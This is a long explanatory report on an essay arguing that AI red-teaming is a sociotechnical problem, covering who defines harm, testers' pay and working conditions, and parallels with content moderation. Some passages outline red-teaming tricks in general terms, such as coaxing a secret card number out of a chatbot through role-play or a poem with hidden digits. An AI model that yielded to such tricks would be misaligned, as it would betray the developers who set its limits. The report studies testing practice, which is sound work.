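# AI red-teaming as a sociotechnical problem: the argument of Gillespie, Shaw, Gray and Suh on values, labor and harms

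## What the essay argues, and why it compares red-teaming with content moderation

Red-teaming means probing a system as an adversary would, to find its faults before others do. With generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, this often means provoking a model into output its makers do not want, such as hateful text or a falsehood stated confidently. In December 2024, Tarleton Gillespie, Ryland Shaw, Mary L. Gray and Jina Suh, then researchers at Microsoft Research, posted an essay about the people who do this work, *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?* They ask who decides what counts as harm, who does the testing and on what terms, and how the testing affects the testers. They argue that AI companies are on course to repeat mistakes that social media companies made with content moderation, the work of reviewing users' posts and removing or limiting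 those that break the rules.

### From war games to chatbots

The US military coined the term "red-teaming" for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy and looked for weak points in the defense. Red stood for the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy during the Cold War. Gillespie and colleagues take this history from Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015). Zenko finds an older model in the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. Cybersecurity firms later borrowed the term for trying to break into a building or computer network while a blue team defends it, and AI developers took it from them.

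The term "red-teaming" fits AI less neatly than it fits network security. An intruder either gets into a network or does not, but nobody has settled what it would mean to "break" a language model. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, includes this as one of the open questions. CSET's researchers add that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", or testing a model to learn what it can do.

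Most red-teaming exercises follow a common pattern. Singh and colleagues describe four steps in Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report by two nonprofit groups based on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. Organizers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behavior, and analyze the results so that developers can fix the faults and test later models. Suppose developers give a chatbot a fake credit card number and tell it to keep the number secret. A tester asks for the number and the chatbot refuses. She tries again as a cardholder who has lost her card, and then asks for a poem with the digits hidden in it. If one of these attempts works, she saves the conversation, the developers change the model or its filters, and somebody tries the same trick on the new version. Exposing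 a fake card number counted as an achievement at one public event, according to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, as did getting a wrong answer to a math problem. A tester can also play somebody harmless, such as the user in one of the essay's examples who has a history of eating disorders and asks for dieting advice.

### Why companies and governments took it up

Companies had commercial reasons to adopt red-teaming quickly. Business customers want chatbots that do not make things up, and in 2024 Air Canada was held liable for a false statement its support chatbot made to a passenger. Gillespie and colleagues reason that the first company to make its models behave reliably could dominate the market, and that red-teaming also reassures the public, regulators and investors. By 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all had red teams, as Zhang and colleagues noted in their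 workshop proposal *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024). In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues described Microsoft's work on more than 100 products, but still considered many questions about how to run such operations open.

Governments quickly supported red-teaming. In May 2023 the White House announced that leading developers would submit their language models to public red-teaming at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) presents the event as typical of a wider trend in which people who disagreed about how to regulate AI could still agree on red-teaming. That October President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to share their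 red-team results with the government. The order also required federal agencies to write guidelines for such tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. It does not cover the working conditions of the people who do the testing. Some researchers doubt that red-teaming deserves this official enthusiasm. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warn that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

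### The essay and its three versions

The authors' central term is "sociotechnical", which describes a technology together with the people, organizations, rules and incentives around it. They explain it from two positions. To someone who evaluates AI systems, red-teaming is an assessment that should be well designed, effective and replicable, while to a sociologist it is "a specific kind of labor, done by specific sets of people" in specific institutions.

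Both descriptions can fit the same session, but they lead to different questions. If a test is replicable, it should not matter who carries it out. This is mostly true for the credit card number, since anyone who extracts it has found the same leak. It is less true for a joke about an ethnic group, where one tester may record a harm and another may see nothing to report. The result then depends partly on which tester the company hired and what it told them to look for.

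Other researchers have taken the same view. Zhang and colleagues wanted their workshop to map the people who do red-teaming, their methods and the organizations they work in. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners. Gillespie, Shaw, Gray and Suh did no comparable fieldwork for their essay. They are trained in science and technology studies, labor, psychology and design, and they draw on their earlier work. Gillespie wrote *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), about content moderation, and Gray wrote *Ghost Work* (2019) with Siddharth Suri, about the hidden labor behind automated services. Gray and Suh also worked with Zhang on a study of people who handle harmful content for AI companies.

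The authors state that they used no information internal to Microsoft, their employer. This protects them from accusations of leaking or doing public relations, but it also means that readers learn nothing about Microsoft's red team, one of the best known in the industry, that an outsider could not have found. The essay can therefore make a parallel with moderation plausible, but it cannot establish how common any of the conditions it describes are.

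The essay exists in three versions, each with a different noun after "sociotechnical" in the title. The noun was "system" in the version of 12 December 2024, "challenge" in the 2025 revision, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, and "problem" in the version of 7 January 2026. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, printed the essay under the last title in its February 2026 issue. By then, Shaw had left Microsoft for a doctorate at the University of Southern California.

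Most of the argument stayed the same, though some revisions matter. The 2024 text treated Biden's executive order as still in force. In 2025 the authors added the statement about method, the contrast with replicable assessment, and a passage on the order's end. In that passage they predicted that red-teaming would "certainly" return in later regulation, which they changed to "likely" in print. They also widened their definition of red-teaming generative AI. In 2024 they defined it as provoking a model into bad responses; from 2025 they acknowledged that it can also concern the security of the underlying model, which is closer to the older cybersecurity sense.

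### How social media companies learned to moderate

In the history the authors have in mind, social media companies realized they needed large numbers of moderators only when users complained, journalists wrote about what was appearing on the platforms, or employees came across it themselves. The companies improvised their first rules. Kate Klonick, in a 2018 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, recorded an early one as "Feel bad? Take it down".

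Only the feelings of the companies' own engineers and other staff counted. Gillespie and colleagues write that these employees found some harms obvious and did not recognize others. Silicon Valley's engineers were unlike the worldwide public that used their products, and they often underestimated what women, marginalized racial and ethnic groups, and people with stigmatized sexual or gender identities faced online.

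As the volume of content grew, companies handed much of the moderation to contingent workers. Outsourcing cut costs but left workers with less protection, less job security and few ways to advance. The public saw little of this because companies treated their rules and procedures as proprietary and used non-disclosure agreements to keep moderators from speaking about their conditions. The secrecy eventually became a political liability because people who objected to a decision could not find out what values it was based on.

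The harm to moderators became public partly through lawsuits. Moderators had reported symptoms that lasted long after they left the job, including post-traumatic stress disorder. The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual used by American psychiatrists, includes repeated exposure to traumatic material at work in its criteria for the disorder, and moderators relied on this when they sued their employers. *The New York Times* reported on one such case, against Facebook, in September 2018. Most of the large platforms now offer mental health support and limit how much of the worst material a moderator sees, though many were slow to do so.

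### What the authors see happening again

Anthropic's 2022 paper on red-teaming and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 cover largely the same harms as a platform's content moderation rules: graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, terrorism, self-harm, child abuse and misinformation. User complaints and critical press coverage pushed AI companies to act, as they had platforms.

Gillespie and colleagues also see a resemblance to the early platforms in how red-teaming was improvised. They report that testers began work while design teams were still wondering which harms to look for, so the testers drew up their own lists. OpenAI described its method for GPT-4 as starting with a guess about where the highest risks lay, testing there, and adjusting along the way. A sensible engineer would approach any new product this way, and the procedure alone is no evidence of bad judgment. Their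 objection is stronger when it concerns who makes the guess. If employees make it in private, the risks they overlook go untested, and outside researchers have little chance to notice.

The remaining parallels concern the workforce. Companies have begun to shift red-teaming from their own staff to outside vendors, often overseas, as they did with moderation. Like moderators, the testers spend their days with disturbing material. The industry also treats the work as temporary, expecting software to take it over soon, but the authors reject this view. In the 2024 version, they explicitly cited the precedent that platforms still employ human moderators after twenty years.

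Some of these parallels are better supported than others. The lists of harms are published, so anyone can compare them. The authors also expect testers to suffer as moderators did, but they infer this mostly from content moderation, and they acknowledge that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

### Where the comparison strains

A moderator judges what someone else has posted, while a red-teamer writes prompts to draw harmful material out of a model. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues call this "interactional labor" and argue that conversing with the model in the role of a malicious user can cause harms of its own. Gillespie, Shaw, Gray and Suh accept this difference and add that a red-teamer who does the job well uncovers more of the harmful material. On this point, the comparison with moderation may understate the problem.

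The essay may overstate how closely red-teaming resembles content moderation in the size of its workforce. A platform needs more moderation as its users post more, but a red team tests a model that can serve millions of people, so the number of testers need not grow with the number of users. Companies keep releasing new models and features and continue testing after release, but the essay doesn't show that red-teaming will need as many workers as moderation. If red-teaming stays smaller and more specialized, the history of mass outsourcing in moderation is a weaker guide to its future.

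A single judgment can also affect more people in red-teaming than in content moderation. A moderator who removes a post takes it from one user, who knows whom to blame, but developers who act on a red-teamer's report may change what the model will write for everybody. Users then see no removed post and have no decision to appeal. This supports the authors' concern about hidden values, and arguably makes it more pressing than it was on social media.

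AI companies also employ people to review users' chats, and these reviewers resemble moderators more closely than red-teamers do. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviews conversations its systems flag when a user appears to be planning to hurt someone. Like moderators, the reviewers apply company rules to what real people have already written. The essay does not discuss them, though much of what the authors take from the history of moderation would apply to them directly.

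Platforms kept quiet about their moderators, while AI companies advertise their red teams. The essay in Communications of the ACM mentions a short Google documentary about its red team, which had drawn over 1.5 million views by December 2025, and the prominence OpenAI gave to red-teaming when it announced its video generator Sora. More than 2,000 volunteers publicly tested models at DEF CON in 2023. The authors respond that most of what the public knows comes from such promotional material. A film about skilled hackers shows that testing takes place, but not what the testers were told to ignore or how much a contractor earned.

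The experience of content moderation is least useful for security testing. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads Microsoft's AI Red Team, told Microsoft's news site that he regards security, responsible AI and AI safety as facets of one thing. A team with that brief may try to steal data one day and elicit slurs the next. Nobody disputes that a stolen password is a fault, but slurs raise disputes over values, and the platforms' experience is directly relevant to those.

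Gillespie, Shaw, Gray and Suh use the comparison both as a warning and to encourage researchers to coordinate. They write that many scholars criticized content moderation but might have changed more as a coordinated network, and that red-teaming is still new enough for researchers to influence how companies organize it. They offer no evidence that a lack of coordination limited the earlier critics. Platforms had strong commercial reasons to keep moderation cheap and private, and those reasons would have remained even if the academics had been better organized.

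## Who decides what counts as harm

A user asks a chatbot how to grow cannabis at home, and it gives accurate advice. An adult in Toronto may legally grow a few plants, but growing any in Singapore is a serious crime. Whether a red team records the answer as a failure depends on decisions that people make before and after the conversation. People pick the harms to look for and write them down, choose the testers, rate the model's answers, and decide what to fix.

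Gillespie and colleagues argue that AI companies largely decide in private what counts as harm. Companies often admit that their models will produce some harmful content, but rarely explain how they decided what is harmful or why their own staff are the right people to judge.

### Writing the list

A harm taxonomy is a list of the kinds of harm that organizers tell testers to look for. Companies publish the broad categories but mostly not their reasoning, so outsiders cannot dispute the reasons for including one harm and omitting another. Gillespie, Shaw, Gray and Suh acknowledge that this secrecy also limits their own argument, because researchers can so rarely study commercial red teams that nobody knows clearly which harms companies neglect in their lists.

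Interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues show how such lists come about elsewhere. The researchers spoke to people who had worked on datasets of adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke a model into misbehaving. They identified 107 such people by searching public repositories, invited 76 and interviewed 22. Twelve had built their own datasets and ten had reused somebody else's. All were computer scientists by background, fifteen were doctoral students, and only three worked in industry, so the study provides little evidence about the company teams that worry Gillespie and his co-authors. But the researchers first invited the people whose datasets had the most downloads and citations, so many others probably rely on these lists.

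Twenty of the 22 participants treated red-teaming as a search problem. The number of possible prompts is practically endless, and they wanted to find as many as they could that break the model. The other two treated it as detecting bad content, which they could check against labels fixed in advance. Participants generally assessed risk for an unspecified user and seldom asked whether an answer might be worse for a teenager or an elderly person.

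Participants' ideas of risk came partly from the data they used and partly from personal judgment. One participant filled most of his dataset with requests for illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another, whose team was collecting social stigmas, asked people for examples and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A third deleted 100 copyright prompts from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with how its makers had labeled them.

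Participants who reused a dataset rarely challenged its definitions, so they started from an earlier group's judgment of what counts as harm. One participant had difficulty with prompts about smoking cannabis because he was doing his research in a country whose laws differed from those at home. A category called "illegal activity" would cover such prompts without specifying whose law applies.

### Choosing the testers

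Gillespie and colleagues expect employees to overlook harms to people unlike themselves, as happened at the social media companies. They also say that technical staff may have little training in language, culture, history or law, and that their employers do not reward such knowledge. Bringing in outsiders helps only if they know different things. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4, but most came from cybersecurity or trust and safety, the field that polices abuse on platforms.

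None of the 22 academics in the interview study had worked with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming, although one remarked that only a specialist could judge whether a recipe for poison gas was accurate. This lack of outside expertise makes blind spots likely, but neither the essay nor the interviews measured how many more harms a more varied team would have caught.

The organizers' instructions also affect which harms testers look for. One practitioner interviewed for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* observed that testers who receive a list of harms keep falling back on it, even when the organizers encourage them to look further. But Feffer and colleagues found that testers with broad instructions and little time sometimes kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to provoke. A tester in Toronto might never think to ask about cannabis without a list, but if she were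 given one written in Singapore, she would have to report as harmful an answer that she considers ordinary gardening advice. Another practitioner objected that such instructions erase a crowdworker's own values.

### Rating the answers

Most of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed judged success by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a harmful response from the model. This rate depends on what a team considers harmful, even though it looks like a neutral measurement. Suppose that teams in Toronto and Singapore run the same 100 prompts, ten of them about growing cannabis. The model answers those ten helpfully and mishandles five others in ways that both teams consider harmful. If only the Singapore team considers the cannabis answers harmful, it reports a rate of 15 percent and the Toronto team reports 5 percent for the same answers.

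The participants could not settle some other cases. One was whether a model violates copyright by supplying the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. Another was a model giving instructions for a bomb that would not work. One rater may count this as a failure because the model complied, while another may see no harm because nobody could use the instructions. In a third case, a participant asked whether using a phone for a long time damages the eyes. The English answer was a sarcastic warning of blindness, while the Chinese answer told the user not to worry.

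Scale makes careful judgment harder. One participant helped run a competition that produced more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read. Researchers therefore often use another language model to rate the results, although participants complained that these models may give the same prompt different scores. Only eight of the 22 participants reported any human checking, and most had no particular criteria for choosing the people who did it.

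Some participants also filtered their data with classifiers made by AI companies, such as OpenAI's moderation tool, and so adopted the definitions of harm built into them. This strengthens the essay's criticism of in-house taxonomies, because independent researchers can end up using a definition of harm that a company chose in private.

The argument about values applies to most published red-teaming research, judging by a count from Feffer and colleagues. They sorted 104 research papers by whether people would agree about the risk being tested. Of these, 69 tested risks that people would disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 tested risks that nearly everybody recognizes, such as leaking private information. Another 14 covered both kinds, and two covered neither.

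### Deciding what to fix and what to publish

After the ratings are collected, the developer has to decide what to do about them. If it trains the model to refuse all questions about growing cannabis, people in Toronto can't use the model to learn about something that is legal there. If it leaves the model alone, the team in Singapore will find the same fault next time. It could vary the answer by country, but then someone must decide which other laws the model should follow, and whether those include repressive ones.

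In February 2024, Google's attempt to correct bias in its Gemini model went wrong, and the model produced images of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. According to Singh and colleagues, the apparent cause was a hidden technique that added words about diversity to users' prompts so that, for example, a request for pictures of chief executives would not return only white men. People then argued about whether a model should reproduce historical bias or correct it, but Google had already made that choice for them without their knowledge.

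Outsiders seldom learn what a company did with its findings. A 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises: one each on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher, two on versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. Their goals ranged from finding specific national security threats to finding anything "harmful". Organizers published examples of bad behavior from only three exercises, and a full set of attacks, 38,961 in all, from only one. None disclosed the complete cost. Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and outsiders often could not tell whether the problems had been fixed.

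The researchers call it "security theater" when a company calms regulators and the public by announcing that it has red-teamed a model, without revealing what the test covered or what came of it. They concede that companies may do effective work in private. In all six cases, red-teaming also found harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

These exercises date from the first years of commercial chatbots, and practice has since changed in some respects. The EU's AI Act now requires documentation for the most capable models, although the documented tests need not be public. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model from general release, which none of the six exercises had led a company to do. But methods remain inconsistent, and participants in the 2026 interview study still lacked common standards for judging success. Showing whether disclosure has improved overall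 would require a new survey of company practice.

### Involving more people, and testing more than the model

One remedy is to let the public take part. Singh and colleagues argue that a company's employees should not decide alone what behavior is acceptable, and that people who use a system in ordinary life can find failures that professionals would miss. At DEF CON, for instance, a student from a small town in India exposed the limits of one model by asking about her town. The researchers want companies to answer for what they do with the public's findings and people to influence systems that are still under development.

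Existing arrangements fall well short of this. Public events have let people test only systems that companies had already built. Some experts hired as testers chose not to tell the company about a safety problem, because a non-disclosure agreement might then have kept them from discussing it in public. One outside tester never found out whether the developers had changed anything in response to his group's work. A student at DEF CON suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data" while appearing to listen.

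Gillespie and colleagues support involving a wider range of people, but they warn that asking marginalized communities to explain their own marginalization can easily become extractive. A company might ask disabled people to write the insults they hear and rate the model's replies. The company gets a better product, while the participants revisit painful experiences and may get neither payment nor a say in what happens next. Paying them would address part of the problem but give them no power over the result, because outsiders depend on the company's goodwill for access to the model and for any action on what they find.

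Even fair participation can leave disagreements unresolved. Residents of Toronto and Singapore could discuss the cannabis question at length and still want different answers, and somebody would then have to choose. But participation makes the disagreement visible before the developer chooses, which an in-house list cannot do.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) propose a different remedy. They think most AI red-teaming starts too late and covers too little, because it tests a finished model and ignores the organization that built it and the setting where people will use it. They would keep testing models but also red-team the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI, who the project might harm, and what the system must never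 do. A garden center planning a chatbot could then limit the chatbot to discussing plants in its catalog, which would largely avoid the cannabis question.

That example also shows where the proposal works best. A garden center knows its customers and its country, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of the settings in which people will use it. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would require companies to reorganize, that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to AI, and that much of the necessary software does not exist yet. They report no trial of the full scheme. They write that organizations need not address every risk a red team identifies, which leaves the final decision to the company.

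### Present harms and extreme risks

Gillespie and colleagues make their most disputable remark in the conclusion, where they complain that many red teams give more attention to "ungrounded, existential risks" than to harms that people already suffer. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

There is a reasonable case for the remark. Testers have limited time, and one practitioner told Singh and colleagues that measuring one kind of harm first delays measuring and fixing others. Testers can check today whether a chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice to somebody with an eating disorder, but they cannot directly confirm a forecast of human extinction. Officials and civil society groups share the authors' concern, and have objected to hiring decisions at government AI safety agencies for fear that theoretical risks would crowd out other risks.

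However, the essay gives no count or example to show that the remark describes what red teams do. The published research suggests otherwise. The papers that Feffer and colleagues discuss deal mostly with topics like hate speech, sexual images, leaked data and phishing, and the participants in the 2026 interviews worked on similar problems. Company teams may have other priorities, but the secrecy that the essay criticizes prevents anyone from checking.

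People who test for dangerous capabilities can also reply that the phrase conflates severe misuse with threats to humanity's survival. Severe misuse means using a model to do great damage, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers or making a weapon. It could kill many people without endangering humanity as a whole, and testers can measure some of the abilities it requires. For example, they can give a model software with a known flaw and see whether it writes a working attack.

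Events since the essay appeared have strengthened this reply. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their software. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much the model helped find them in practice. There was therefore evidence of a near-term danger, though its size was partly uncertain. The episode is not evidence for or against the risk of human extinction, and the essay's doubts about tests for that risk remain open.

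Testing for severe misuse also raises the question of who decides. Almost everyone agrees that a model that helps criminals hack into hospitals is dangerous, but people can disagree about how much of that danger to accept in exchange for better defenses, and about which organizations should get the model first. Anthropic made both decisions itself for Mythos Preview.

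## Who does the work, and on what terms

A red-teamer may be a salaried engineer, a contractor paid by the hour, or a volunteer at a hacking conference. Gillespie and colleagues observe that people mostly use "red-teaming" to name an activity, which makes it easy to forget the workers.

### The arrangements

Large AI companies have dedicated red teams, but other employees, including some in legal or compliance departments, also test products during development. Companies also invite outside experts, send work to vendors, and recruit crowdworkers, who earn money per task through an online platform. A smaller company that cannot afford its own red team may hire a specialist firm such as Mindgard or Hidden Layer. Volunteers test models at public events. Ordinary users report bad answers with a thumbs-down button, but Gillespie, Shaw, Gray and Suh do not strictly count this as red-teaming because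 the user need not be trying to break anything.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) sorts red-teamers by pay, expertise and relationship to the organizer. Suh and Gray, two of its four authors, also co-wrote the essay. In the table, italicized entries come from this paper and the rest from the essay. "Not stated" means neither source gives the information.

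| Arrangement | Pay | Job security | Access to the system | Relevant knowledge | Freedom to refuse or speak out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Salary | Usually that of a full-time job | Not stated | Technical; often little training in language, culture, history or law | May be unable to refuse; company norms or non-disclosure agreements may prevent public criticism |
| Invited experts | Recognition, credits for using the model, or job prospects | No permanent post | Not stated | Specialist; for GPT-4, mostly cybersecurity and trust and safety | Not stated |
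| Outsourced workers | *By the hour or by the task* | Precarious, with few ways to advance | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Crowdworkers | *By the task* | Precarious | Not stated | No training in Anthropic's project; *may build up knowledge over time* | Opt-outs depend on the organizers |
| Specialist firms' staff | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Volunteers | None | None | Organizers negotiate it with AI companies | From field experts to children | Opt-outs depend on the organizers |
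| Ordinary users | None | None | The public product | Not stated | Feedback is voluntary, but users cannot see where it goes |

The essay names several specialist firms without describing their staff, and it gives no wage for any group. It also cites no source for its claim that invited experts receive recognition instead of money. Zhang and colleagues say that such experts often have formal jobs or contracts.

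Ordinary users may contribute more than the feedback they give by pressing a button. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Some of those chats contained sensitive personal information.

### Three early examples

Anthropic published the most detail about its testers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. Workers chatted with a model and tried to make it say something harmful. After every turn they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They decided for themselves what "harmful" meant, and they did not know which of several models they were attacking.

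Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour and so earn at least $15, California's minimum wage at the time. Workers on Upwork earned $20 an hour.

Paying workers by the task encouraged them to work fast. Some reused a template, repeatedly asking for a term that insulted some group and began with a given letter. About 50 people produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks, so the published dataset mostly reflects what those 50 thought of trying. Other workers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and the researchers did not know whether these workers had the expertise to judge the answers. Of the 115 workers who filled in a demographic survey, 94 described themselves as white and one as Hispanic.

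Red-teaming was also less steady than other work for the company. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a group of about 30 "select" workers who regularly received high-priority tasks and talked to the researchers every day. A second group mainly received red-team tasks, on a less regular schedule.

Gillespie, Shaw, Gray and Suh mention Anthropic's crowdworkers just after saying that companies are moving red-teaming to outside vendors, often overseas. All 324 workers were in the United States, so the example supports the point about outside labor but not the one about overseas labor.

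The essay does not report hours, contracts or individual pay for the more than 50 experts who tested GPT-4. The more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON in 2023 included security consultants and doctoral students, but also novices and children, because the organizers had removed many technical barriers. The authors admire this breadth but doubt that such events can grow easily, since they take a lot of effort to organize. These head counts are a poor guide to the amount of labor, because an afternoon at a conference counts the same as weeks of expert testing.

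### Pay and contracts in 2026

Advertisements for red-teamers in 2026 offered far more than Anthropic's crowdworkers had earned. Many came from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to work on AI models. In July, Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer* offered $70 to $84 an hour to people in Europe and the United States with at least five years' relevant experience. Mercor's *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026) offered $50 to $111, and Claru's *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026) offered $35 to $45 for part-time work.

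High hourly pay did not bring much job security. The July advertisement was for independent contractors, and Mercor reserved the right to end a project early. At $80 an hour, someone working full-time on a project that ends after six weeks earns about $19,000 and then needs another project. A closed version of Mercor's *AI Red-Teamer* advertisement directs applicants to a standing list of candidates, which stays open even when there is no work.

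Some contracts are more stable. Mercor's August 2026 listing for an *LLM Red Team Specialist* offered $60 to $90 an hour for about 35 hours a week, with benefits. A staffing company would employ the successful applicant and might place her at a leading AI lab.

In a January 2026 advertisement, *AI Red-Teamer*, Mercor promised that the more sensitive projects would be optional, but added that pay would depend partly on how sensitive the material was. A tester who turns down distressing work may therefore earn less.

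These advertisements show what a few recruiters offered, mostly to experienced people in rich countries, but not how many people got the work or what they earned in a year.

Outsourced work in Dublin looked much more like content moderation. In April 2026, WIRED's *‘It’s Undignified’* reported that more than 700 employees of Covalen, a contractor for Meta, might lose their jobs. About 500 were annotators who checked the output of Meta's models against the company's rules. Sometimes they wrote elaborate prompts to get past safeguards against child sexual abuse material or descriptions of suicide. According to Shopifreaks' *Meta contractors at Dublin AI labeling firm Covalen protest layoffs* (2026), workers with less than two years' service would receive no severance pay, and the others would get the legal minimum of two weeks' pay for each year of service.

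Covalen fits the essay's prediction better than any of the essay's own examples. The company supplied both content moderation and AI testing, and its workers had little protection when the client needed fewer of them. Red-teaming was only one part of the annotators' job, so a survey limited to people with "red-teamer" in their job title would miss them.

Another Meta project used contractors to test competitors' chatbots. Constantin (2026), in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots*, relays WIRED's finding that hundreds of them pretended to be teenagers and brought up suicide, drugs and sex with Character.AI, Gemini and ChatGPT to see what the chatbots would answer.

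Journalists and unions have documented other kinds of data work, such as the labeling, rating and reviewing that AI systems depend on, in more detail than red-teaming. Their reports cover related jobs, so they cannot establish what red-teamers earn. Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) described people whose work helped make ChatGPT less toxic. The union AWU-CWA and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30 percent of respondents said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that some experts who train models earn $150 an hour or more but still have precarious work.

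### What happens when testers find something

A contract does not show whether anyone will act on a tester's findings. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Some worked inside technology companies, others for outsourcing firms or on government projects, and five were university researchers. The interviewers asked about daily work, methods and workplace dynamics, and identified three ways organizations limit what red teams achieve.

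"Organizational resistance" occurs when an organization refuses to make the changes that a finding calls for. One outsourced tester's team got into the system behind some weather prediction software, paused the sensors and generated false reports of disasters. The leaders at first thought the reports might make good publicity on social media. Then they became furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks, because they wanted the blue team, the defenders, to win. Another tester said his boss hinted at the same thing on the fifth day of an exercise, to avoid trouble later.

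Testers who report serious faults are unwelcome partly because red-teaming starts late. Eleven participants said that it started only once developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. A serious fault found that late means expensive rework and a missed launch.

"Organizational inertia" means that red teams find little because habits or instructions keep them from looking properly. One participant said that testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for the same kinds of faults, which the developers had already defended against. In another case, a manager told testers not to use any attacks described online, assuming the engineers had already blocked them, and nobody on the red team checked whether they had.

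Ren and colleagues use the term "organizational mediocracy" for doing just enough to avoid punishment. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company did not want to be the least compliant firm in AI safety and would aim to be "the second least". An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Such a test can satisfy a regulator and still miss every harm that does not involve a word on the list. One company developing a therapy chatbot did more than the minimum and arranged counseling for test users who showed signs of distress.

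When the interviewers asked whom the work protected, participants gave vague and inconsistent answers. One mentioned gullible people, another mentioned teenagers, and a third mentioned only the customers of her company's shopping platform. Few had used any research on actual users. Testers who do not know whom they are protecting will find it hard to argue that a fault justifies delaying a product.

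The researchers also conclude that red-teaming often falls to people with little authority. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. Elsewhere, four part-time interns made up the entire red team. One woman said that her managers had gradually given all testing of AI-generated pornography to women, because men who disliked the work had moved to other tasks or left, and the managers thought women were less likely to quit.

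The evidence about junior staff comes from several workplaces, but the claim that women bear more of the burden rests largely on one woman's account of one company, in a sample of 15 men and two women. In her account, the people who complain get moved and the work falls to those who don't. The claim deserves a larger study, especially since the same thing could easily happen elsewhere.

The study had seventeen participants, some of them recruited through other participants, so it can show that these pressures exist but not how common they are. Chinese rules on sensitive content also shaped some of the work. Companies in other countries face different rules, but wanting to release a product on time is not unique to China.

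### Will software replace the testers?

Gillespie and colleagues doubt that software could ever fully replace testers' judgment on contested topics, because public attitudes keep changing. They add that people are doing the work now, whatever happens later. This is plainly right, and it is enough to justify studying the testers' working conditions. The prediction is harder to assess, because red-teaming could still need people, but far fewer of them.

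By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had run more than 80 operations, and Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the growing number of products and risks had made fully manual testing impractical. So the team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that automates parts of an attack. A tester sets a goal, such as getting a chatbot to help with a scam. The software can then write many versions of a prompt, send them to the chatbot, and have another model score the replies. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, repeated attempts also show how often it fails.

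The scoring works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. It is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team turned to specialists. Bullwinkel and colleagues also want people to decide which risks matter most, to judge how an answer would come across in another culture, and to assess how a chatbot treats someone in distress.

The essay cites a paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues for the view that the "human element" will always be necessary. They make the weaker claim that it is "crucial", and they base this on the tools of 2024. Their paper is also not an independent check on the essay, since they too worked at Microsoft and thank Suh for her feedback.

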